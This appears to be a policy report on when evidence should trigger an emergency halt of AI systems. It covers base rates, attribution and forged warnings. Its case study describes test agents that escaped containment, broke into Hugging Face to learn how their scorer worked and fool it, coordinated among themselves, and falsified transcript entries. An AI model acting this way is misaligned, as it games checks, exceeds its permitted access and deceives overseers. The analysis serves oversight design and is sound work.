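To see how to read an alarm, suppose a regulator watches one widely used frontier model with a detector that gives a result every week, and this week it sounds. In this invented example, real danger occurs in 1 week in 1,000, or about once in 19 years. The detector catches 90% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 2% of safe weeks, or about once a year.

If one week in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector sounds in 90% of dangerous weeks and 2% of safe ones, then an alarm has about a 4.3% chance of being real. It would be easy to mistake the 90% detection rate for that chance. Over 100,000 weeks, the detector would sound in 90 of the 100 dangerous weeks and 1,998 of the 99,900 safe ones, so only 90 of its 2,088 alarms would be real.

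The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. An alarm is 45 times as likely in a dangerous week as in a safe one (90% divided by 2%). The odds of danger before the alarm were 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 45 gives 45 to 999, a probability of about 4.3%.

The alarm has therefore made danger 43 times more likely, but the week is still probably safe. That increase is ample reason to call in investigators. Whether it justifies a halt depends on how much harm a needless halt or a missed danger would do, which later sections discuss. A week without an alarm doesn't prove safety either, since the detector misses one real case in ten, but it does lower the chance of danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800.

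A regulator with money to improve the detector should usually spend it on reducing false alarms. If the detector caught every real case, an alarm would still mean only a 4.8% chance of danger. If engineers instead cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2%, an alarm would mean a 31% chance.

### When a second alarm adds little

Suppose a second detector, with the same rates, sounds in the same week. If the two are fully independent, so that neither one's errors make the other's more likely, the regulator can multiply the odds by 45 again. The odds that the warning is true become 2,025 to 999, a probability of about 67%, up from about 4% with one alarm.

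Real detectors are rarely that independent. Two that use the same logs may both raise an alarm over the same harmless anomaly. In the table below, the second detector still catches 90% of real cases, but with each row it repeats more of the first detector's false alarms.

| Share of the first detector's false alarms in which the second also sounds | Likelihood ratio of the second alarm | Chance of real danger after both |
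|---|---|---|
| 2% (fully independent) | 45 | 67% |
| 10% | 9 | 29% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 17% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 1 | 4.3% |

In the last row, the second alarm adds no information, so the probability of danger stays at the original 4.3%. An official who assumed the two alarms were independent would wrongly conclude that danger was more likely than not.

Between mid-July and early August 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI, then Anthropic, then the UK AI Security Institute reported agents acting against outside systems without authorisation. Officials could have mistaken these reports for three separate confirmations, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that all the incidents happened under the same conditions, with some safety classifiers off, nobody monitoring in real time, and a route to the internet for the agents. Anthropic also found its cases, the earliest from April,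 by reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face disclosure, so part of the apparent surge probably came from people looking harder.

Correlated alarms can still be real, however. The Institute asks whether models from both companies have crossed the same capability threshold. If they have, the incidents share a dangerous cause. To work out how much evidence a second report adds, an official has to estimate how likely that report would have been if the first were a false alarm.

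### The number nobody knows

The base rate in the example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With the same detector, if real danger occurred in 1 week in 100, the chance of danger would be 31% after one alarm and 95% after two independent alarms. If it occurred in 1 week in 10,000, the chances would be about 0.4% and 17%. Two officials who agreed about the detector but assumed these different base rates could therefore differ by a factor of 70 on the chance of danger after a single alarm.

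Published counts are of little help. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to outside systems it had no permission to enter, about 1 run in 23,500. Developers rarely publish the total as well as the failures. But this count gives neither a base rate for loss of control nor a detector's false-alarm rate, because a mistake in the test set-up had left internet access open and none of the six was a loss of control in the strict sense.

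Some researchers doubt that this kind of calculation suits the problem. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, cite literature arguing that classic probabilistic methods cannot apply to loss of control in complex systems that include AI. They prefer to trace how control could fail, partly because a system can become dangerous even when every component works as intended.

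That is a good reason to distrust any single figure. But officials still have to assume something about how common danger is, since anyone who orders a halt on one alarm is already acting as if it were fairly common. They should repeat the calculation with low, middle and high base rates and see whether the decision changes. Developers could start measuring false alarms now by running detectors during ordinary weeks and investigating every alarm.

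### Gaming the list, and dangers nobody listed

If a government publishes its triggers, people can work around them. A developer could split one incident into several small ones or describe a real escape as part of a test. Attackers could keep their activity just below a threshold or imitate the signs that would force a halt, which a later section discusses. Models might also learn to avoid the listed behaviours during tests.

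Gomez and colleagues judge the risk from publishing their own analysis to be low, because the weaknesses they describe are already visible in public legal texts. That is a fair defence of their paper, but it doesn't apply to a detector's exact settings, which are not public and would help an evader much more. A government could publish the categories of trigger and what follows from each, and show the settings only to independent auditors. But keeping the settings secret would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether an alarm was genuine or officials had wanted a halt anyway. Counting related incidents together, as DORA requires, would at least stop a developer from gaining much by splitting them up.

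The second half of the objection is that a fixed list covers only dangers somebody has already imagined. WHO's rules address this by requiring countries to assess any event of potential international concern, even one with an unknown cause. Countries must notify WHO if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of spreading across borders, or it carries a significant risk of leading to travel or trade restrictions.

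Gomez and colleagues considered novelty as a criterion for AI incidents but rejected it, partly because novelty alone doesn't justify escalation. Under WHO's rules, novelty isn't enough alone either, but it counts towards the total. WHO's approach seems better for a field dominated by what Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call "unknown unknowns".

Such an open category works only if reports can come from outside the developers. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, note that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems. Somani and colleagues recommend disclosure channels and protection for company employees who report a danger. An open category will bring in more false alarms than a fixed list, so a report under it should start an investigation before anyone considers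 a halt.

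## Establishing whether an AI system acted on its own

Investigating a warning involves attribution, which means establishing whether the cause was an AI acting on its own, a human using an AI, a badly set-up test or an ordinary software failure. The answer affects whether a halt would help and which system it should cover. An order to switch off ChatGPT won't stop criminals who are running a downloaded model on their own computers. A developer whose own test has gone wrong can end it quickly, but only once somebody there realises what is happening.

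### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | Evidence in its favour | Who holds the evidence | Time to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person directed the AI | Instructions that ask for the harmful act; accounts, payments or rented computers that lead to a person | The model's provider and cloud companies, or only the attacker if the model runs on private machines | Days with the provider's help; otherwise months or never |
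| The AI pursued a goal nobody intended | Instructions that rule out the act; recorded reasoning that acknowledges this; new routes around each obstacle | The developer, or whoever is running the AI | Days for basic logs, weeks for the motive |
| Somebody misconfigured a test | A test running at the time; settings that left a way out; reasoning that treats a real target as part of the exercise | The developer or its testing contractor | Hours, once somebody knows which test to check |
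| Ordinary software failed | The same failure whenever engineers repeat the same inputs, with no adjustment to obstacles | Whoever runs the software | Hours to days |
| A mixture | Signs of several of these at once | Several organisations, which have to compare records | Weeks |

These times are rough estimates, drawn mostly from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

Thousands of actions at machine speed suggest that software is doing the work, but they don't show who chose the target. In the Chinese state-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, Claude did most of the hands-on work, but people chose the targets and approved the important steps. From its own logs, a victim would have seen an automated attacker. Anthropic could see that people were directing the attack because it had their accounts and instructions. It could also ban those accounts without cutting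 off other Claude users.

How a system behaves after its operator steps in can be more revealing. A faulty program usually fails in the same way again, while an agent pursuing a goal may try another way to reach it. But an agent will also do this if a person keeps telling it to, so the investigator still needs to see the instructions it was given.

Investigators can also read the reasoning that many models write out as they work. Suppose a model in a security test attacks a real company. If it wrote that the company was part of the simulation, the set-up of the test is the likelier cause. But if it attacked after writing that the company was off limits, a better description of the test might not have stopped it. Misconfigured tests are common enough for this distinction to matter. Anthropic's six cases of unauthorised access all arose in a misconfigured test, and Meta and Google have disclosed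 misconfigured tests of their own.

### How investigators traced the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in software that supplied them with program packages. They then found login details that other people had accidentally exposed online, and used them to get into Hugging Face's systems.

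| Date | Event | What people knew about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th | Hugging Face knows that it has an intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | It has identified an autonomous AI system, but not the model or who was running it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI has not connected the attack with its tests |
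| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity linked to ExploitGym | OpenAI knows that agents are misbehaving on its own network |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | Both have good reason to think that the agents were OpenAI's |
| 21 July | OpenAI names its models in public | Everyone knows whose agents they were, but the motive is still unclear |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one | The public has a detailed account of the agents' recorded reasoning |

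Hugging Face quickly worked out what kind of attacker it faced, partly by using AI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and did in hours what would normally take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

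These logs couldn't show who was responsible. Hugging Face suggested that the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one. In fact, a developer was running its own models with the safeguards turned down, a possibility Hugging Face hadn't listed. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. According to Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Hugging Face suspected a leading AI company because the attack was so sophisticated. Its public disclosure did not mention that suspicion.

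The two companies found the link by matching records they held separately. OpenAI's technical report says its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Together with the credentials and OpenAI's records of the test, the server name was strong evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. The server name alone could have meant that an intruder had taken over an OpenAI machine.

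That was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. It could easily have taken longer if Hugging Face had not noticed and announced the attack, or if OpenAI had been unwilling to compare records with a company its agents had just broken into. OpenAI learned only weeks afterwards of another incident, in which its agents had accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and until then it had no reason to look for a cause.

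OpenAI could also have caught the behaviour before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their tests. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

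On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the package software. OpenAI took that system offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its security tests on 7 July. The agents were on the internet again the next day. Leaders responsible for incident response had not yet realized that the agents were communicating with one another or understood why this mattered.

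### Why the agents did it

Accounts of the agents' motive changed over the following month. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Fortune (2026) suggested on 29 July that the models may not have considered this cheating. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical review told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

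The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task in the test. But their recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their logs and reject any answer obtained improperly. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

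OpenAI had not set up its scorer to read the logs, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

METR found that the instructions told each agent to use only one specified flaw in the practice software, so nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. It also found that the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, which contradicts the suggestion that they didn't see it as cheating. METR also reported that, according to the test's designers, 30% to 40% of the tasks may have been impossible to solve in the intended way. This mistake in the test pushed agents towards cheating.

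The instructions also became less clear as the incident went on. Agents on the message board gave one another assignments, and a researcher at OpenAI told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances. An agent that joined late might therefore have treated another agent's request as an order, and anyone who read only the original prompts would have missed this possibility.

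These findings depend on records that the agents had tried to alter. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases that METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, and the agents' stated reason was to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. METR couldn't rule out subtler falsification. (Outsiders who forge evidence in order to bring about a halt are a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

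METR's three investigators also had only six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts to review, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. That model was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no case of it lying about the transcripts but was not confident that it would have detected one. METR did find that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it described an agent's plainly deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making the deception clear.

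OpenAI chose which dates METR would examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. But METR took no payment and reported no removal that affected its conclusions. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. METR acknowledged, in comments reported by The Decoder, that a full investigation covering such questions could take weeks or months. An official deciding on an emergency halt would have to act long before then.

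### A control failure or a loss of control?

OpenAI had told its models to find and exploit software flaws, but METR found that the instructions limited them to a specified flaw in practice software, and no one had directed them to attack another company. Adam Thierer's earlier statement to Reason that the system had followed directions therefore describes the skills the agents used better than their choice of target.

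Others blame OpenAI without claiming that it directed the attack. Klonick, a law professor, argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its containment and then presented the result as proof of how capable its models were. She thinks OpenAI's account suits a company preparing to go public and steers Congress towards kill switches, when independent audits and liability for harm would address the real failure. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, similarly argues that talk of autonomy or intent lets the company avoid responsibility for neglecting basic engineering.

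Platformer takes the opposing view that OpenAI lost control of its models, the models hacked one of the company's partners, and OpenAI didn't notice for several days.

Klonick's argument looks stronger given OpenAI's own report, published four weeks after her article. The company had given many agents the same login for a shared system, overlooked early warnings and restarted its tests only a day or so after its first repairs. But poor containment explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them attacked a company that they had recognized in their own reasoning as outside the task. By August OpenAI was describing the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026), and its technical report included lessons for both security and alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals that people intend.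 The best explanation is therefore that the test was badly built and badly monitored, and that the agents used the opening to pursue a goal nobody had given them.

This was not a loss of control in the strict sense, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. According to transcripts METR read, some of the agents still running noted that their logins no longer worked and decided to wait. OpenAI began containing the incident on its own side on 19 and 20 July. The incident would probably qualify as a loss of control under Uuk and colleagues' looser definition.

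On 19 July, a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access, so removing the original agents would not have been enough. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that every task using the research model's family had been shut down, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

For a halt, it matters more which system was attacking than who was to blame. METR attributes about 95% of the agents to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The public could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but the copies in the test ran without the public version's full safeguards. A government order to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from the public would have cut off all its users without stopping any of the agents.

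### RAND's exercise with an unknown attacker

RAND has tested how senior officials might react when they don't know whether an AI, a foreign state or somebody else is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each run lasted two hours and had two stages.

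In the first stage, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second stage, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

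The four runs had 50 participants in all. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The groups ranged from one made up entirely of people with government experience to one with a single such person among twelve.

In the first stage, the participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the agents could spread. Participants saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close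 cooperation.

Participants also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre is a form of halt, and participants were willing to do it before they knew the cause.

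But all four groups doubted that the US could shut down the affected systems on a wide scale. They wanted to know which systems were most at risk and whether officials could switch off only those. Participants also thought they would act more aggressively, even if it was disruptive, when they were uncertain about further attacks. A government that doesn't know the cause may therefore order a broader halt than the evidence supports, because it can't rule out another attack.

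The exercise shows how participants reasoned about a scripted crisis. The researchers wrote the script to explore loss of control, so it is not evidence that such an attack is likely. The report doesn't count how many people favoured each response. The script also supplied a confirmed culprit after one week. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack were about as quick, but the victim and the operator were willing to share their records. A government suspected of an attack would be unlikely to hand over its server logs, and the officials accusing it might not believe the logs anyway.

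### When attribution can wait

Officials can order a halt before they know the cause if the halt would reach the dangerous system under every plausible explanation and would be easy to reverse. OpenAI did something like this on 19 and 20 July. It began stopping its ExploitGym tests soon after the alert, when it had no sign of a link to the Hugging Face attack. Stopping them made sense whether the cause was an agent, an intruder or a fault, and if the decision had been a mistake, the company would have lost some research time.

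Its decision on 27 June shows the opposite danger. Responders correctly traced the activity to a test, but took that as a reason to let it continue. A test that reaches real systems can do real damage, so an investigator should ask whether the harm is continuing before asking whether somebody planned the test. The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing (see the section on legal triggers) could encourage the same mistake.

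A halt to a widely used public model requires more attribution, because a mistake would disrupt far more people. Officials need to know which model is involved, which version of it, and who can switch it off, but they don't need to know the motive. On 16 July 2026, no government could have issued a useful order based on Hugging Face's disclosure, because it named neither a model nor a company. The sensible step that day would have been to ask every leading developer to check its own tests and outgoing internet traffic. This would have taken little effort and might have revealed OpenAI's part a few days sooner.

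A halt can also destroy the evidence needed to explain the incident that prompted it. When OpenAI replaced its compromised package system on 6 July, the change erased the messages on the agents' first message board, and METR later saw only one transcript from before that date. An emergency order should therefore require the developer to copy its logs and messages before it wipes anything, as long as copying them doesn't delay the shutdown.

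Unlike a halt, retaliation against a state can't be reversed, so officials shouldn't begin it until they have established who was responsible. In RAND's scenario, a president who blamed China for a rogue AI's attack could have started a war with the country whose help the US most needed. Officials could make the same mistake in a real incident. Anyone who had to name a culprit on 16 July 2026 would have known that an AI had attacked an American company, that nobody could identify its operator, and that hackers linked to the Chinese state had run an AI-driven campaign the year before. They could reasonably have suspected China, but the AI agents that carried out the attack belonged to OpenAI.

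## Checking whether the warning was fabricated

If officials will halt an AI system in response to a warning, an attacker may be able to get it shut down by faking one, without breaking into the system. The more hospitals, companies and security teams rely on a model, the more harm its sudden withdrawal does, and the more an attacker stands to gain.

A hostile state might fabricate a warning to disable the AI tools its target uses for defence just before a cyberattack. Others might do so to collect a ransom or damage a competitor. TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security firm Guardrail Technologies, said in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that a shutdown button at every major AI company would be "a prize for anyone who wants to steal it". Marlin's company sells protection against such threats, but the history of Poland's railways supports the point.

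None of the main AI incidents of 2026 is a documented induced shutdown. When the government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, Anthropic disputed the importance of Amazon's finding but not that the researchers had obtained it. OpenAI's agents really did break into Hugging Face. An induced shutdown may have happened without being documented, since people would probably record a successful one as a justified halt or an honest mistake. For now, the best evidence on induced shutdowns comes from outside AI.

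### Three ways to induce a halt

An attacker could forge evidence of danger, provoke a real system into alarming behaviour, or forge the halt order itself.

Forged evidence describes an event that never happened or attributes a real event to the wrong system. Investigators can expose it by comparing it with records the attacker couldn't access.

Provoked behaviour is harder to deal with because the logs are genuine. Checking them for tampering will reveal nothing wrong, so an investigator has to look at what people fed into the system beforehand. The danger may also be real. If any member of the public could get the same result, the developer has a problem to fix, whatever the motives of the person who found it. But if the result depended on special access, or on a test with the safeguards off, halting the public version might help only the attacker.

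Someone who forges a halt order doesn't need to fabricate any evidence, so the company that receives it has to check who sent it. After a call like the one Anthropic reportedly got in June, a company could easily believe a fake call.

### Forged stop signals on Polish railways

In August 1980, a freight train and a passenger train collided near Otłoczyn in Poland, killing 67 people. Dispatchers knew the trains were heading for each other but could not stop them. Poland then introduced radio-stop, a radio signal that makes every train within range brake. Z Biegiem Szyn's *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023) recounts this history and the evening of 25 August 2023, when somebody repeatedly sent the signal near Szczecin and the Russian national anthem played over railway radios.

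About 20 trains stopped that night, and service resumed within hours, according to Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) put the number stopped or delayed over the weekend at nearly 100. Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reported that another 25 trains stopped in four regions the following Tuesday.

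Officials knew that the signals were unauthorised but not who had sent them. Zbigniew Hoffmann, secretary of the government's national security committee, said he had no doubt that Russia was responsible. Stanisław Żaryn, the deputy coordinator of the special services, said there was no information to show it. The Russian anthem played with the signals was weak evidence, because anybody with a recording could have played it. A leading cybersecurity website thought the incidents were probably a prank (Notes from Poland, *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system*, 2023). Police arrested two men, one of them a serving police officer, whom prosecutors accused of sending the signal three times on the Sunday morning. More false signals followed the arrests.

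The railway could identify a fake stop signal without finding who sent it. In Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, Ireneusz Merchel, then head of the network operator, said that after a stop the dispatcher and driver immediately check with each other whether the signal came from their area. If it didn't, trains move again within minutes.

This check is often needed. According to the State Commission on Railway Accident Investigation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the operator recorded 1,033 emergency signals in 2024, of which only 63, or about 6%, were legitimate. Of the rest, 806 came from outside the railway and 164 came from staff who had no good reason to send them. Polish state auditors had earlier counted 1,873 unauthorised signals between 2012 and mid-2017, and 58 accidents that the system prevented in the same period. Some senders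 were thieves who stopped freight trains to rob them.

A needless stop usually delays a train by a few minutes, while a missing signal could lead to dozens of deaths, so a warning system can be worth keeping even when more than nine in ten of its alarms are unjustified. A society could not tolerate that rate of misuse if each false signal took a major AI model offline for 18 days, as the June order did.

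But quick checks don't stop a persistent attacker. Poland's Internal Security Agency, ABW (2025), announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. Several agencies took months to catch him.

### Planted evidence at the 2018 Winter Olympics

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disabled IT systems at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, shortly before the opening ceremony. The attack was real, but the attackers had planted evidence to make investigators blame somebody else.

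The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky obtained a sample from a client, a ski resort. The file contained a record of how its programmers had built it, which analysts treat as a kind of fingerprint. This record was a "100% match" with earlier malware from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Kaspersky found no such match in any other file it knew, according to a passage quoted by Security Affairs. The evidence would have looked conclusive to an official who stopped there.

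Igor Soumenkov, a Kaspersky researcher, then compared the fingerprint with the rest of the malware and found that somebody had forged it, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) announced the result about a month after the attack. Other clues also conflicted. SecurityWeek reported that Kaspersky had found signs of a group linked to the Russian government, while another firm, Intezer, had found links to China. The British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020, in a statement cited in *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in the NATO-accredited CCDCOE's collection of cyber cases.

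Analysts believed the fingerprint because they trusted that kind of evidence, which is also why it was worth forging. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) warned that blaming the wrong country could lead to sanctions or war. Similarly, an attacker could break into a company and leave traces of a particular developer's AI model, so that officials responding to real damage would halt the wrong system.

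The Hugging Face investigation was better protected against this kind of deception because Hugging Face and OpenAI compared records they held separately. A forger trying to frame OpenAI would have had to plant matching evidence at both companies.

The company that built the system could also fabricate a warning. Zubrzycka-Wasil, in *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, describes 30 trains that would not run after a competitor of their manufacturer had serviced them, although nothing was wrong with them. The maintenance company hired hackers, who found software that produced false failures, in some cases after a train had spent more than ten days at a rival's workshop. The hackers suspected the manufacturer of trying to win back maintenance contracts. Zubrzycka-Wasil works for Poland's state auditors, who have not investigated the case, so this remains an allegation. The fault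 messages alone would not have revealed the code, so someone outside the manufacturer had to read the software that generated them.

### The drones at Gatwick

Between 19 and 21 December 2018, Gatwick Airport near London closed for a total of 30 hours after people reported drones near the runway. New sightings kept forcing the airport to shut again, and the authorities eventually called in the Army. The closures disrupted 1,000 flights and more than 140,000 passengers. They cost airlines about £50 million, according to The Independent.

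Sussex Police later counted 129 drone sightings at Gatwick, 109 of them from people it considered credible. Thompson (2019), in *Gatwick drone inquiry has ‘no lines of inquiry’ left to pursue*, lists a pilot, airport workers and airport police among the witnesses. FlightGlobal reported that the police concluded from these statements that at least two drones had taken part in a "deliberate criminal act". According to The Week's *Gatwick drone* (2019), the police identified 96 people of interest and arrested two, but closed the investigation after nine months and £800,000 without a conviction. Guernsey Press' *What happened during the Gatwick Airport drone incident?* (2021) still called the sightings "unexplained" and reported criticism of the police over an unreleased report.

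A large number of witnesses is weaker evidence than it seems. Staff at an airport that has just closed because of drones will be looking for drones, and may mistake other lights for them. A recovered drone, or a radar or radio trace from the time of a sighting, would have been much stronger evidence than another witness.

No one has proven that the drone sightings at Gatwick were fabricated. If the police were right, someone flew real drones to set off an alarm, and checking the witnesses' honesty would have exposed nothing. The airport would have been right to close, but closing would also have given the attacker the shutdown they wanted. If the police were wrong, there may have been no attacker. In both cases the airport needed a way to establish that the danger had passed, which is harder than confirming a sighting. A regulator that halts a model will have the same difficulty unless it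 decides beforehand what evidence would allow the model back into service.

### What forgery does to the probability

In the running example, the regulator's detector catches 90% of dangerous weeks, and an alarm means about a 4.3% chance of danger. If an attacker forges an alarm in another 1% of safe weeks, then over 100,000 weeks the regulator gets 90 real alarms, 1,998 ordinary false ones and 999 forgeries. The chance that any one alarm is real falls to 2.9%. If the attacker forges alarms in 10% of safe weeks, it falls to about 0.75%.

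A second, independent detector helps only if the attacker can't fake that one too.

| Share of safe weeks with a forged alarm | Chance of danger after one alarm | After two alarms, if the attacker can fake only one | After two alarms, if the attacker always fakes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 67% | 67% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 57% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 0.75% | 25% | 0.8% |

If an attacker can fake both alarms, the second can't expose a forgery, because it will sound whenever the attacker fakes the first. The second alarm still filters out ordinary false alarms, which explains the rise from 2.9% to 7.2% in the middle row, but this makes little difference when forgeries are common.

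Officials can't measure the forgery rate once and rely on the result. Unlike ordinary false alarms, forgeries will probably become more frequent if a regulator acts on them, since each success shows other attackers that the method works. An attacker may also send false alarms to hide a real attack. At the 10% rate, an official who calculated the odds correctly might ignore almost every alarm, including the 90 real ones.

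### Why a sensitive trigger is cheap to attack

With two independent detectors, the regulator could order a halt when either one sounds. That rule would catch 99% of dangerous weeks, but an attacker would need to fake only the alarm that is easier to fake. Even without forgery, the rule would produce about two false alarms a year.

Requiring both alarms would make the trigger harder to abuse, because the attacker would have to fake both, and would reduce ordinary false alarms to about one in 48 years. But the regulator would then miss 19% of dangerous weeks, up from 1%.

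The designers of older railway systems had a similar choice and usually favoured stopping. Yaniv Mallet of the rail security company Cylus told Industrial Cyber that they had not seen a stopped train as a concern or planned for deliberate, large-scale attempts to stop trains. Officials designing an AI trigger should plan for this kind of abuse. They can still act on weak evidence if the action is brief and easy to reverse, such as restricting one capability for a few hours, and ask for evidence that is harder to forge before extending it.

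### What the defences cost

Checking a warning through an independent channel is the most useful defence because it catches honest mistakes as well as forgeries, but it takes time. A Polish dispatcher can reach a driver within minutes because they already have a direct line to each other. Hugging Face and OpenAI did not compare their evidence until a week after the attack had ended. Developers and regulators could shorten that delay by agreeing in advance whom to call and which records to compare. However, even a well-rehearsed check may take too long if the danger spreads within minutes.

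Authenticating an order is quicker than checking the evidence behind it. A developer could confirm a telephoned demand by calling back on a number it already holds, or require approval from two officials. This adds a few minutes, or much longer if one of the officials can't be reached. It doesn't help when a real official has been deceived by forged evidence.

Authentication can also create new weak points. Poland's rail network operator, PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe, says its new digital radio system, GSM-R, greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised stop signals. But Piotr Combik of CISO #Poland, an association of security chiefs, warned Industrial Cyber that trains also brake when they lose the GSM-R connection. An attacker who disrupted that connection could stop far more trains than one false radio-stop signal would. An AI system that shuts down whenever it loses contact with a regulator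 would have the same weakness.

Preserved logs let investigators see whether somebody altered the evidence or provoked the behaviour. The AI Kill Switch Act would set up a system for keeping such records, according to Computer Weekly. The copies need to be stored where neither the AI nor the people under investigation can change them, since an agent may falsify its own records, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Reading the logs can take days, so they are of little help in the first hour. Keeping the copies outside the company would also expose users' conversations to more people.

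Keeping thresholds partly secret makes a trigger harder to evade and leaves a forger unsure how much evidence to fake. Secrecy works poorly against insiders, and information that many companies need for their work may not stay secret. For example, the technical specification for radio-stop was publicly available online so that different railway companies' equipment could work together. Secrecy also weakens accountability, which officials could partly address by disclosing the threshold after each halt and then changing it.

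## Weighing a warning that comes from a rival

A warning can be genuine even if it comes from someone who would profit if officials acted on it. Amazon, whose finding led to the June order, invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Most people who know frontier models well enough to spot a danger work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies, or serve a government that wants its own country's companies to win. If officials ignored all of these people, they would have very few warnings left to consider.

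### Warnings that suit the company giving them

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called advanced AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as 404 Media reported. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to one's own advantage. Sacks also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

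The mechanism behind the charge is plausible. Complying with safety rules takes lawyers, testers and paperwork, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. A large company that frightens lawmakers into passing such rules may therefore gain more than it pays.

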